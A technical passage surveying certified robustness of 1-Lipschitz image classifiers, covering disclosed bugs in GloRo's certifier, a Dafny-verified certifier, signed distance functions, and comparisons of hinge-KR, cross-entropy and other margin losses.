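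The most serious flaw is in its power iteration. After each pass, the code should rescale the vector to length one, but it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, to avoid division by zero. This is harmless for ordinary weights but not for very small ones. If a layer consists of a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one pass multiplies the vector by 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the added 10⁻⁹, so the rescaled vector has length 0.09 instead of 1. Further passes shrink it again. The code estimates this layer's Lipschitz constant as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low, and the error is larger for smaller weights.

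Tobler and colleagues exploited this flaw with an ordinary MNIST network that had no robustness training and an accuracy of 98.45%. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. Because ReLU(u/2) = ReLU(u)/2, the two changes cancel, so the true Lipschitz constant stays essentially the same and the network is as easy to fool as before. But once the weights are small enough, each halving cuts GloRo's estimate for that layer by more than half, and its bound for the whole network collapses.

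The code then reported a CRA of 98.42% at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified pictures, out of 10,000 in the test set, so the true figure can't be much above 13%. Someone could publish such a network online with a false claim of robustness, and a user who checked the claim with GloRo's code would wrongly confirm it.

A second flaw is in how the code handles ties. When it looks for the highest-scoring class other than the predicted one, it should leave out only the predicted class, but it also leaves out every class with the same score. If all scores are equal, no class remains for comparison and the code certifies the output at any radius, although the input lies exactly on a decision boundary. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They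 reported both bugs to the developers. A third flaw comes from rounding, which makes the computed Lipschitz constant zero when the weights are about 10⁻³⁸, so the code certifies everything.

### A certifier with a machine-checked proof

To rule out such errors, Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that checks whether code meets a formal specification. Their specification requires that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, then for any input that produces this output, all inputs within ε of it receive the same predicted class. The proof covers both the code and the mathematics behind it, although it takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms.

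The program first computes a Lipschitz bound for the gap between each pair of classes by multiplying the norms of all layers before the last by the distance between the two classes' rows in the last layer. It needs to do this only once per network. For each output, it then checks that the gap between the predicted class and every rival is larger than ε times the bound for that pair.

The approximations in the first stage can make the computed norms too large but never too small. The program uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers and finds the norms by Gram iteration. To keep the fractions manageable, it truncates each entry to 16 decimal places after every step and adds a bound on the error this causes to the norm. It computes square roots by Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. That average is never below √x, so the result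 is an upper bound whenever the program stops.

The table shows results for networks that Tobler and colleagues trained with GloRo's method, and how long a 2021 laptop took to compute the Lipschitz bounds.

| Data set | Radius | Accuracy | CRA, Dafny | CRA, GloRo code | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| FashionMNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
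| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

Certifying an output afterwards takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. Using the verified certifier lowers CRA by at most 0.22 percentage points. This small difference also suggests that GloRo's flaws have little effect on networks that nobody has manipulated. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training, but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

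The Dafny program handles only dense ReLU networks without bias terms, which partly explains the low accuracy on CIFAR-10. Biases would be easy to add because they cancel when two inputs are compared, but the convolutions and sorting activations of hinge-KR networks would need further proofs. The specification also treats the network as a function on real numbers, but the actual network rounds at every layer. The scores it passes to the certifier may therefore be slightly wrong, even though the certifier's own arithmetic is safe.

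## How close the certificate comes to the true distance

The certificate is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. If a 1-Lipschitz network gives a picture a score of 0.3, the boundary is at least 0.3 away, but it could be 3 away. The certificate is exact only if the score falls by one for every unit of distance on the way to the nearest boundary point. Under certain conditions, the function that minimises the hinge-KR loss has this property for its training pictures. A trained network only approximates that function, and the experiments published with the loss give little information on how closely.

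### The signed distance function

The signed distance function d of a two-class classifier gives the distance from x to the nearest point of the decision boundary, counted as positive in the positive class and negative in the negative class. Therefore, if a classifier's score equals d, its certificate is the true distance.

This function is always 1-Lipschitz, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof with two cases. If x and y are in the same class, let p be the boundary point nearest to y. The distance from x to p is at most ‖x − y‖ + ‖y − p‖, so |d(x)| exceeds |d(y)| by at most ‖x − y‖, and the same holds with x and y exchanged. If x and y are in different classes, the line segment between them crosses the boundary at some point w, so |d(x)| ≤ ‖x − w‖ and |d(y)| ≤ ‖w − y‖. Because the signs differ, the change in d is |d(x)| + |d(y)|, which is at most ‖x − w‖ + ‖w − y‖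 = ‖x − y‖.

The signed distance function gives exact certificates for any boundary. No other 1-Lipschitz function with the same boundary can have a larger score anywhere, because its certificate would then exceed the true distance. In the four-point example, the zigzag is the signed distance function for boundaries at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5.

Classifying by signed distance predates the work on adversarial examples. Boczko and Young (2005), in *The Signed Distance Function*, observed that most classifiers are designed to reconstruct a function that only indicates the class, and proposed reconstructing the signed distance instead. On linear test problems, their method made half as many errors on average as standard support vector machines.

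### When a unit gradient gives the exact distance

Where x has a single nearest boundary point x\*, the gradient of d has length one and lies along the line between x and x\*. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *Robust-by-Design Classification via Unitary-Gradient Neural Networks*, use this to write the nearest boundary point as

x\* = x − d(x) ∇d(x).

A partial converse also holds. If a smooth function has a gradient of length one throughout an open region containing the function's boundary, then it equals the signed distance to that boundary in some possibly smaller region around it. The proof shows that a path following the gradient is the shortest route to the boundary.

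The result can't extend to the whole space unless the boundary is flat, because the only smooth functions with a unit gradient everywhere are those of the form w·x + b with ‖w‖ = 1. For example, the signed distance to a circle of radius 1 is ‖x‖ − 1, which has a kink and no gradient at the centre, where every point of the circle is equally near. If a network has a curved boundary, its gradient can have length one almost everywhere at best, and only if its activations have kinks, as MaxMin and the absolute value do.

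When a function has kinks, a gradient of length 1 no longer guarantees an exact certificate. For example, suppose a function of one variable equals t up to t = 1, falls to 0.5 at t = 1.5, and then rises again with slope 1. Its slope is 1 or −1 except at the two kinks, but at t = 1.5 the certificate is 0.5 and the boundary, at t = 0, is 1.5 away. Layers that preserve the gradient's length therefore make exact certificates possible but do not guarantee them.

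For classifiers with several classes, Brau and colleagues (2023) require every layer before the last to have a Jacobian J with JJᵀ = I, which rules out layers with more outputs than inputs. In the last layer, the difference between any two rows of weights must have length one. The difference between any two scores then has a gradient of length one, so the certified radius is the whole score margin, with no division by 2 or √2. This does not in itself make the radius larger. One way to build such a last layer is to divide a matrix with orthonormal rows by √2, but this also divides the margin by √2, which offsets the gain from not dividing by √2 in the certificate.

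With three classes, the score differences often cannot all be signed distances, because a signed distance has a gradient of length 1. The gradient of f₁ − f₃ is the sum of the gradients of f₁ − f₂ and f₂ − f₃, and two unit vectors add up to a unit vector only if the angle between them is 120 degrees. If the classes lie in parallel stripes, the gradients are parallel, so they cannot all have length 1.

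### Learning the distance from artificial negatives

The hinge-KR loss can produce the signed distance without these conditions on the layers if the negative class surrounds the positive one closely enough. Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) prove this for problems such as detecting industrial defects, where all the training examples come from one class, in *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They fill the rest of the input space with artificial negative examples, leaving a gap of width 2m around the positive class.

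If the hinge loss is zero, real examples score at least m and artificial ones at most −m. Every point on the edge of the real class has an artificial example 2m away, so a 1-Lipschitz function must score exactly m on the edge and −m on the other side of the gap. The KR term pushes scores up inside the class and down outside it, as fast as the slope limit allows. The result is the signed distance to the edge of the class, plus m. Béthune and colleagues state the theorem for every λ > 0, but this argument requires λ to be large enough to remove the hinge loss, as is the case for separated classes in general.

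Two ordinary classes of pictures don't satisfy the theorem's condition, because almost all of the space around them is empty. A space with thousands of dimensions is too large to fill with artificial pictures, so Béthune and colleagues concentrate them where they matter most, near the level where the network's score is −m. They start from random pixel values and move each picture towards that level in a few small steps along the network's gradient. The network then trains against these pictures, and the process repeats.

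On two-dimensional toy data, the trained scores approximately equalled the signed distance. A conventional network's scores on the same kind of data soon exceeded 1,000, and its steepest measured slope ranged from 27 to 1,421, depending on the data set.

For pictures, Béthune and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random picture from the class scores higher than a random picture from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. An attack of size ε can lower one score by ε and raise the other by ε, so the certified AUROC counts only pairs in which the picture from the class scores more than 2ε higher. The table gives averages over the ten classes of each data set.

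| Data set | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.5% | 78.4% | 57.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.4% | 38.4% | 22.5% |

The averages hide large differences between classes. At 72/255, the certified figure is 96.2% for the digit 1 and 14.1% for the digit 2. Even an exact distance to the boundary is not much use if the boundary is in the wrong place. On CIFAR-10, the method is only slightly better than guessing even without an attack, while two older methods without certificates reached 64.8%. When Béthune and colleagues trained it on photographs of cats and used dogs as the outsiders, the AUROC barely exceeded 55%. They attribute this to the Euclidean distance, which is a poor measure of how much two pictures differ in content.

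In two or three dimensions the method works much better, because one can sample the whole space densely. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (Coiffier and Béthune, 2024) trains 1-Lipschitz networks with the hinge-KR loss to represent solid objects. The networks come close to the real signed distance, even though they are trained only on whether each sampled point is inside or outside the object. A 1-Lipschitz network that is zero on the surface can't overestimate the distance to it, so from any point x a program can move by |f(x)| in any direction without crossing the surface, evaluate the network again, and continue. If the network underestimates the distance, the program needs more steps but still reaches the surface. A robustness certificate corresponds to the first step alone, so an underestimate means a smaller certified radius.

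### The ideal hinge-KR function

An ordinary classifier has two real classes and no artificial examples to fill the gaps. For this case, Serrurier and colleagues (2022) describe what the gradient of the best function f\* would look like. Let x be a training picture and z its partner in the optimal transport plan. They state that:

- z lies in the direction of the gradient at x, or directly opposite to it, depending on the class of x;
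- the point x − f\*(x) ∇f\*(x) lies on the decision boundary;
- no other boundary point is nearer to x.

If x is in the positive class, the score falls by one per unit of distance from x to z, as with the KR classifier. The certificate at x is therefore exact if x has a positive score and z a negative one. Because the gradient has length at most one, the score can fall this fast only in the direction opposite the gradient, so the gradient must point from z towards x.

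For such a function, a single gradient would be enough to find the nearest adversarial example. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step along the gradient, would be as good as any other attack if its step had the right length. Serrurier and colleagues tested this on two concentric snowflake shapes in the plane, where the computed steps ended on the trained network's decision boundary.

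For image classifiers, each premise of the argument is doubtful. The argument requires the network to be an exact optimum, but training only approximates one. If the slope between a picture and the boundary is 0.5 instead of 1, a score of 0.3 means that the boundary is 0.6 away, so the certificate is half the true distance. The step f(x) ∇f(x) is then only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 long, a quarter of the way to the boundary. Serrurier and colleagues allowed for this in their original paper by multiplying the step by a factor c ≥ 1 that depends on the picture, but they did not report the values of c, which would have shown how loose the certificates were.

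The classes must also be separated, and the hinge margin m must be small enough, for x and z to lie on opposite sides of the boundary. If the network misclassifies x, the score starts on the wrong side of zero and keeps falling towards z, so it doesn't cross zero. Serrurier and colleagues (2022) think the result probably still holds when the classes overlap, but their evidence is experimental. Their condition on the margin is also too loose, as the four-point example showed.

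Even with an exact optimum, a finite training set may leave a picture with partners in several directions. For example, with a positive point at 0 and negative points at −1 and 1, the function 0.5 − |t| is optimal for m = 0.5. The certificate at 0 is exact, but the function has a kink there, so it has no gradient to follow.

The more serious problem is that the loss determines f\* only at the training pictures and on the lines between partners. Every 1-Lipschitz extension of these values has the same loss, even if its slope elsewhere is far below one. A new picture will almost never lie on one of these lines, so the theory does not guarantee that its certificate is exact.

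A certificate is a lower bound on the distance from an image to the decision boundary, and any successful attack gives an upper bound. Together they limit how far the certificate can be from the true distance for a given network and image. If the certificate is 0.30 and an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.33, the certificate is at least 90% of the true distance.

### The attack experiments in the original paper

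Serrurier and colleagues ran many attacks on their first hinge-KR networks but did not report the certificates. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures, and the eyeglasses task, with 16,914 celebrity photographs for training and the same number for testing. They compared the hinge-KR networks with adversarially trained networks and other Lipschitz-constrained networks. For each task, all networks had the same layer sizes but different activations and weight normalisation.

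One test applied DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, to 2,000 test pictures. Another combined several attacks, including FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and keeps the total change within the radius. It used 500 pictures and counted a picture as a failure if any attack succeeded. Serrurier and colleagues report that the hinge-KR networks were the most robust to the combined attacks on all three tasks, at small and large radii.

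The paper gives detailed figures only for the eyeglasses task. The table shows accuracy without an attack and at radius 5. The last three networks all have gradient norm preserving layers and differ in their loss.

| Network | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.04% | 82.96% | 61.35% | 13.17% |
| Hinge loss alone | 97.2% | 37.70% | 34.90% | 29.46% |
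| Cross-entropy | 94.51% | 43.90% | 48.02% | 32.81% |
| Hinge-KR | 96.07% | 64.01% | 69.79% | 56.44% |

Hinge-KR's ordinary accuracy is about two percentage points lower than adversarial training's, but its accuracy under the strongest attack is far higher, at 56.44% compared with 13.17%. Both attack figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network is therefore weak at this radius, but a better attack might lower hinge-KR's figure considerably.

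The PGD attacks do not appear to have been well tuned. PGD can start with the FGSM step and then improve on it, so with suitable settings it should do at least as well. Here, though, the hinge-KR network's accuracy was nearly six points higher under PGD than under FGSM. It was also higher at radius 2, at 88.75% under PGD and 87.44% under FGSM, and the cross-entropy network shows the same pattern at both radii. PGD was much stronger than FGSM against the adversarially trained network, so its settings may have suited that network but not the 1-Lipschitz ones. Serrurier and colleagues list the radii they tried, but not the size or number of PGD's steps.

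They describe the hinge-KR accuracies as similar for all attacks, and conclude that the best attack follows the gradient, as the theory predicts. The three accuracies are within 1.4 points of one another at radius 2, but differ by up to 13 points at radius 5. The Carlini-Wagner attack also fooled the network on 7.6% more of the pictures than FGSM did. Either the FGSM step was too long for some pictures, or the trained network differs from the ideal function. Béthune and colleagues (2023) later cited the claimed similarity as a reason to test their one-class networks with PGD alone.

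Certified robust accuracy does not depend on how well an attack is tuned. In the eyeglasses task, the share of pictures classified correctly with a score of magnitude 5 or more would have given a lower bound to compare with the 56.44%. The appendix of the original paper derives the certificate for several classes but reports no certified accuracies. For the convolutional networks, certified accuracies would also have required strict bounds on the layers.

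### Accuracy and saliency maps on larger images

Serrurier and colleagues (2022) later trained networks on much larger problems. Their ImageNet networks reached accuracies of 67% and 70%, and another network distinguished cats from dogs with 96% accuracy, compared with 98% for an unconstrained network. Training took three to six times as long as for unconstrained networks. They give no certified robust accuracy alongside these figures.

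Ordinary accuracy does not measure the size of the certificates. Dividing every score of a 1-Lipschitz network by 1,000 keeps the network 1-Lipschitz and leaves its predictions unchanged, but makes every certificate 1,000 times smaller. Brau and colleagues warn in their tutorial that a 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin can give certificates that are correct but close to zero. One example is the accurate CIFAR-10 network with adaptive orthogonal convolutions, none of whose certificates reached 36/255.

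The settings for ImageNet suggest that its certificates may be small too. The hinge term stops rewarding larger certificates once they reach the margin, which was only 0.05, and with λ = 500 the KR term has far less weight. Serrurier and colleagues also did not scale the colour values to between 0 and 1. If the values span 255, a radius of 0.05 corresponds to 0.05/255 on the usual scale, 720 times smaller than 36/255. This is only an indication, since many certificates may exceed the margin.

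The 2022 paper is mainly about explaining classifiers' decisions. A saliency map uses the absolute value of the gradient to show how strongly the score responds to each pixel. These maps tend to be noisy for ordinary networks. If the gradient of a hinge-KR network points towards the other class, its map should show which parts of the picture would have to change for the classification to change.

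Serrurier and colleagues used a fidelity measure to test whether replacing the pixels that a saliency map marks as important lowers the network's score. On ImageNet, with random noise as the replacement, the plain saliency map had a fidelity of 0.240 for the hinge-KR network and 0.004 for the unconstrained one. The gap was much smaller on cats and dogs, with 0.091 for the hinge-KR network and 0.080 for the unconstrained one.

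They also argue that hinge-KR networks don't need SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over many noisy copies of a picture, because the plain gradient map is already almost the same as the averaged one. The evidence is strong on celebrity faces, where the distance between the two maps was about 450 times smaller than for the unconstrained network, but on ImageNet it was only 14% smaller.

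Serrurier and colleagues compared the maps with human judgement using ClickMe, a collection of ImageNet pictures with records of which regions people find important. The hinge-KR networks' maps matched human judgement better than those of more than 100 other networks, including one trained explicitly for such agreement.

These results concern the direction of the gradient, not the size of the certificate. Dividing all scores by 1,000 would not change the pattern of any saliency map.

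The gradient can also guide changes to a picture until the network assigns it to another class. The altered picture is a counterfactual explanation, meaning that it shows what would have had to be different for the network to decide otherwise. In the eyeglasses task, these changes add marks around the eyes and the top of the nose, or partly erase the glasses. Serrurier and colleagues acknowledge that the altered pictures are less convincing on ImageNet, and suggest that a transport plan may be hard to define for every pair of 1,000 classes.

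## Margin-based losses and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Huster, Chiang and Chadha objected in 2018 that defences based on the Lipschitz constant "suffer from some representational limitations" that may keep them from working on harder problems. Béthune and colleagues accept this for regression, where a 1-Lipschitz function can't take the values 0 and 10 at two inputs 1 apart, but they reject it for classification. Any ordinary network g has a finite Lipschitz constant L, so g/L is 1-Lipschitz. Dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so g/L makes the same predictions as g and has the same adversarial examples.

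The argument also covers networks that limit each layer separately. In a ReLU network, one can divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm and rescale the biases to match. Because ReLU(cu) = c ReLU(u) for every positive c, this only divides the scores by the product of the norms.

Béthune and colleagues tested the claim on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, after replacing every label with a random one. A network can fit such labels only by memorising the pictures. A 1-Lipschitz network with three dense layers reached a training accuracy of 99.96%. With the hinge-KR loss, 91% of the training pictures had a certificate of at least 36/255, compared with 38% with cross-entropy. Certificates this large are possible because the training pictures are far apart, and a certificate can reach half the distance to the nearest picture with a different label. Accuracy on new pictures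 was 1%, no better than guessing.

Dividing a network's scores by an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its decision boundary, but its certificates may be very small. GoogleNet's layer-based bound is almost 10¹³, so after this rescaling it would keep its accuracy, but its certificates would be too small to be useful. The signed distance function gives the largest possible certificates for a given boundary, but even these are small if the boundary runs close to the images, so training has to move the boundary away from the images to make them larger.

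Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, argue that a 1-Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. They prove that the average margin loss in training is at least the error rate minus a sampling term and minus twice the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. They show that this complexity is at most the Lipschitz constant times the average length of an input, divided by the target margin. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR image has a length of about 28, so for a target margin of 0.2 the bound is about 140. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, subtracting twice this bound gives a negative number, which puts no useful limit on the loss.

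The random-label test also measures this capacity directly, and it showed ample capacity at a radius of 36/255. Images of different classes limit how large each other's margins can grow, but the argument that a limited capacity is shared out is based on experiments.

### Where each loss concentrates training

Let R be the true class's score minus the highest other score. Suppose the whole score vector is 1-Lipschitz, so the certified radius is R/√2. A radius of 36/255 requires a margin of m = 0.2. To keep the formulas short, suppose also that there is only one other class.

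The hinge loss is (m − R)₊. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax function gives the true class. With a scale factor τ and an offset m, it becomes

(1/τ) log(1 + exp(−τ(R − m))).

Béthune and colleagues call τ the temperature, but Brau and colleagues use the term for 1/τ. As τ grows, this loss approaches the hinge loss.

Several published losses are variants of this formula:

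- Lipschitz-margin training, from Tsuzuku and colleagues, uses τ = 1 and an offset of √2Lε, where L is the current bound on the network's constant.
- GloRo adds an extra class whose score is √2Lε above the highest score other than the predicted class's. A picture has a certificate of ε exactly when this extra class does not win. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to the longer list of scores.
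- EMMA, the loss that Hu and colleagues used for LipNeXt, adapts the offset to each picture, so that it demands a large radius mainly against the classes that are actually close.
- Certificate regularisation, from Singla and colleagues, subtracts γ(R)₊ from cross-entropy. This extra term is the KR term applied to the score margin, but only for correctly classified pictures.
- Logit annealing, from Lai and colleagues, multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the true class's probability after the offset. The factor is close to zero for pictures that already have a large margin.

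The gradient of each loss shows how strongly training pushes a picture's margin upwards. For cross-entropy with an offset, the push is 1/(1 + exp(τ(R − m))). For logit annealing it is

(1 − p)^β (1 − p − βp log p).

The table compares an image at R = 0.1, half the target, with one at R = 1, five times the target. The ratio between the two entries matters more than their sizes, because the learning rate can compensate for a common factor. Where a loss has free parameters, their values are illustrative.

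| Loss | Push at R = 0.1 | Push at R = 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| KR term alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Certificate regularisation, γ = 0.5 | 0.975 | 0.769 | 1.3 |
| GloRo, L = 1 | 0.668 | 0.450 | 1.5 |
| Lipschitz-margin training, L = 1 | 0.525 | 0.310 | 1.7 |
| Cross-entropy, τ = 1, no offset | 0.475 | 0.269 | 1.8 |
| Hinge-KR, λ = 10 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Logit annealing, τ = 1, β = 5 | 0.091 | 0.0046 | 20 |
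| Cross-entropy, τ = 10, offset 0.2 | 0.731 | 0.0003 | 2,180 |
| Hinge | 1 | 0 | no limit |

With one rival and the full offset, EMMA gives the same push as Lipschitz-margin training.

At τ = 1, the offset hardly matters. The margins of a 1-Lipschitz network are so small that the exponential is almost linear over their range, so every image gets a gradient of similar size. GloRo and Lipschitz-margin training avoid this because they don't fix the Lipschitz constant L at 1. If L rises to 10, all margins and the offset rise tenfold, and GloRo's ratio for the same two images becomes about 2,000. Raising L therefore has the same effect as raising τ.

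Unlike with the other losses, the gradient of hinge-KR with respect to the margin never falls below 1 in magnitude, however large the margin. The parameter λ separately sets the ratio of the gradient below the target margin to the gradient above it. With cross-entropy, a single parameter controls both how sharply training concentrates on images below the target and how quickly the gradient fades above it.

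Certificate regularisation also has a constant push at large margins, but its flaw is that, near the boundary, it pushes harder on a picture that is already right than on one that is narrowly wrong. At γ = 0.5, a correctly classified picture at R = 0.1 gets a push of 0.975, while a misclassified one at R = −0.1 gets only 0.525. Lai and colleagues criticise this jump and the way the extra term dominates the gradient. At R = 5, for example, cross-entropy contributes 0.007 and the extra term 0.5.

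### When cross-entropy and hinge become the KR objective

The KR objective has the same gradient at every score. Any loss approaches it when the loss's own gradient hardly varies over the scores that the network produces. For two classes with a single score f, a Taylor expansion for small τ gives

log(1 + exp(−τ y f)) = log 2 − τ y f/2 + τ² f²/8 − …

The first term is constant, so if τ is small enough for the later terms to be negligible, minimising the average loss means maximising the average of y f, which is the KR objective. When the classes are equally common, the largest average of y f is W/2, so the lowest average loss is approximately log 2 − τW/4.

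The quadratic term still has one effect. It sets the position of the boundary, which the KR objective does not determine. Among the shifted copies of a solution, it selects the one with the smallest mean square, which is the one whose overall mean is zero. When the classes are equally common, this is the centred classifier of Serrurier and colleagues.

The hinge loss gets there at a finite setting, since the KR classifier minimises it once m exceeds all the scores.

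In the four-point example, we can solve for the best function at every τ. The two middle points share a signed score s, and the two heavier outer points have a score of 1 − s. For τ below about 0.37, s is −0.5 and the solution is the KR classifier, which has a 40% error rate. Above that, s rises with τ and becomes positive at τ = log 2 ≈ 0.69, where the errors disappear. It is 0.17 at τ = 1 and 0.48 at τ = 10. It approaches the zigzag's 0.5 but never reaches it, because at equal scores, raising the scores of the heavier outer points would still lower the loss.

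Standard software uses τ = 1. Béthune and colleagues partly blame this default for the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks, which can't compensate by enlarging their scores as unconstrained networks can.

### The accuracy-robustness front on CIFAR-10

Béthune and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with 0.4 million parameters many times on CIFAR-10, using hinge, hinge-KR and cross-entropy losses with different loss parameters. They plotted accuracy against certified robust accuracy (CRA) at 36/255. Each loss traced a front along which higher accuracy came with lower CRA. With loss parameters that favour accuracy, a network of this kind reached 88.2%.

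They give detailed figures for cross-entropy from another experiment, which used a network of 1.6 million parameters and no data augmentation. The last column gives accuracy under a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack.

| τ | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 | PGD at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% | 56.8% |
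| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% | 48.2% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% | 43.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% | 39.5% |

The best τ falls as the radius grows, from 8 for plain accuracy to 2 at 36/255, 1 at 72/255 and 0.5 at 108/255. Lowering τ below 0.5 reduces both plain accuracy and accuracy at all three radii.

τ also affects how tight the certificates are (last column). Accuracy under attack exceeds CRA by 21.7 percentage points at τ = 8, but by only 2.5 at τ = 0.25. With a small τ, training keeps rewarding larger scores, so the network uses more of the slope it is allowed. The choice of τ therefore depends on whether one needs a proof of robustness. At 36/255, the network with τ = 4 classified more images correctly under attack than the one with τ = 2, but had certificates for fewer.

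Béthune and colleagues do not rank the three losses, and their experiment would not be a fair test of whether hinge-KR dominates. They varied λ but kept m at 20 on images with pixel values from 0 to 256. In the multi-class version of the loss that they recommend, a score margin of 20 certifies a radius of 10 if each score is 1-Lipschitz, or 14 if the score vector is. The hinge term therefore stopped favouring larger margins at a radius well below 36, where they measured robustness. A larger m might have given hinge-KR a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness at that radius.

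The random-label test favours hinge-KR, but cross-entropy was trained there with τ = 256, which gives almost no reward for margin. Serrurier and colleagues found a clear advantage for hinge-KR on the eyeglasses task, but they tested robustness with attacks, not certificates, and compared single networks. Béthune and colleagues point out that one training run per method can't settle such a comparison. Two runs may lie at different points on the same accuracy-robustness front, so whole fronts need to be compared.

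Their experiments on FashionMNIST suggest that a network's place on the front depends on the final value of τ, not on its earlier values during training. Two networks that started at τ = 1 and τ = 4 and both ended at τ = 2 had validation accuracies of 77.5% and 77.2%, and gave the same prediction for 93.5% of the validation images. Larger networks moved the whole front towards higher accuracy and robustness.

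### Later comparisons of losses

Lai and colleagues compared three losses on CIFAR-100. The median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with logit annealing. The variance of the radii was highest with certificate regularisation, at 0.100, compared with 0.080 for logit annealing and 0.073 for cross-entropy. This fits the gradients in the table above, since certificate regularisation keeps enlarging margins that are already large. Logit annealing had the highest CRA at radii up to 0.6.

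The benefit of logit annealing depends on the data. The table shows their network, BRONet, with and without it.

| Data set and network | Loss | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 86 million parameters | without annealing | 48.8% | 36.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, 86 million parameters | with annealing | 49.3% | 37.6% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 37 million parameters | without annealing | 80.5% | 68.9% | 42.7% |
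| CIFAR-10, 37 million parameters | with annealing | 81.2% | 69.7% | 40.7% |

On ImageNet, every figure improves, so the new loss moves the front outwards. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and CRA at the small radius rise by less than a point while CRA at the large radius falls by two, which may only be a move along the same front. When Lai and colleagues added millions of generated images to CIFAR-10 and used an older network, accuracy instead fell by 0.3 points and CRA at 108/255 rose by 1.1.

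The trade-off persists in large models. Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt on ImageNet twice, each time setting the largest radius in the loss to 1.5 times the test radius. The version for radius 36/255 had an accuracy of 57.0% and a CRA of 41.2% at that radius. The version for radius 1 had an accuracy of 41.0%, which is 16 points lower, and a CRA of 22.4% at that radius.

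Published CIFAR-10 networks show the same trade-off. A large network of almost-orthogonal layers has a CRA of 49.0% at 108/255, higher than any LipNeXt trained without extra data, but its accuracy is 71.6%, compared with 85.0% for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. These two networks differ in their layers as well as their losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

None of these later comparisons includes hinge-KR, and Brau and colleagues omit it from their survey of losses for Lipschitz-bounded networks. There is good theoretical reason to expect hinge-KR to give tighter certificates than hinge alone, but no published accuracy-robustness front here shows that it beats well-tuned cross-entropy.

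### Generalisation

Robustness on training images is of little use if it doesn't carry over to new ones. Béthune and colleagues prove that for 1-Lipschitz functions on a bounded set, the lowest achievable training loss converges to the lowest achievable test loss as the number of examples grows. This holds for the hinge, hinge-KR and cross-entropy losses. It fails if neither the slope nor the size of the network is limited, because for any finite training set some network has almost no training loss and an arbitrarily large test loss.

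Training an unconstrained network with cross-entropy tends to increase its Lipschitz constant. The loss on two images with different labels can approach zero only if the difference between their scores grows without limit, which requires the Lipschitz constant to grow without limit too. In a test on MNIST, the largest spectral norm of any layer grew fivefold over 25 epochs, although validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

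The convergence theorem doesn't specify how many examples are enough. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, networks trained with a small τ needed fewer examples to approach their full-data accuracy, but that accuracy was much lower. With τ = 0.25, accuracy was 33.8% after training on 2% of the data and 40.6% after training on all of it. With τ = 8, the figures were 37.8% and 62.8%.

Béthune and colleagues also bound the number of examples needed for classifiers that abstain when the score is below a margin m. Their bound uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. Two points with opposite labels must be at least 2m apart, so the dimension is the number of points that fit into the input space at that spacing. It is finite and doesn't depend on the network's size, so they conclude that enlarging the network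 doesn't risk overfitting, provided that m is suitable.

This guarantee has no practical use for images. With the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 and m = 36/255, comparing volumes shows that more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ points fit. A training set of 50,000 images is far too small for the bound to apply, and the random-label network shows that a 1-Lipschitz network can memorise a set of that size.

### Margin regularisers without a hard constraint

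Other methods try to increase the distance from inputs to the decision boundary in networks with no fixed bound on the slope. Increasing the score margin isn't enough, because scaling up the scores increases the margin without moving the boundary.

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) divide the score margin by the length of its gradient and penalise the network when the result is below a target. This ratio is the exact distance to the boundary for a linear classifier, but for a curved one it is only an estimate and can be too large, so the method gives no certificate. For example, if the margin along a line is R(t) = 1 − t², the estimate at t = 0.1 is 0.99/0.2 = 4.95, while the boundary at t = 1 is 0.9 away.

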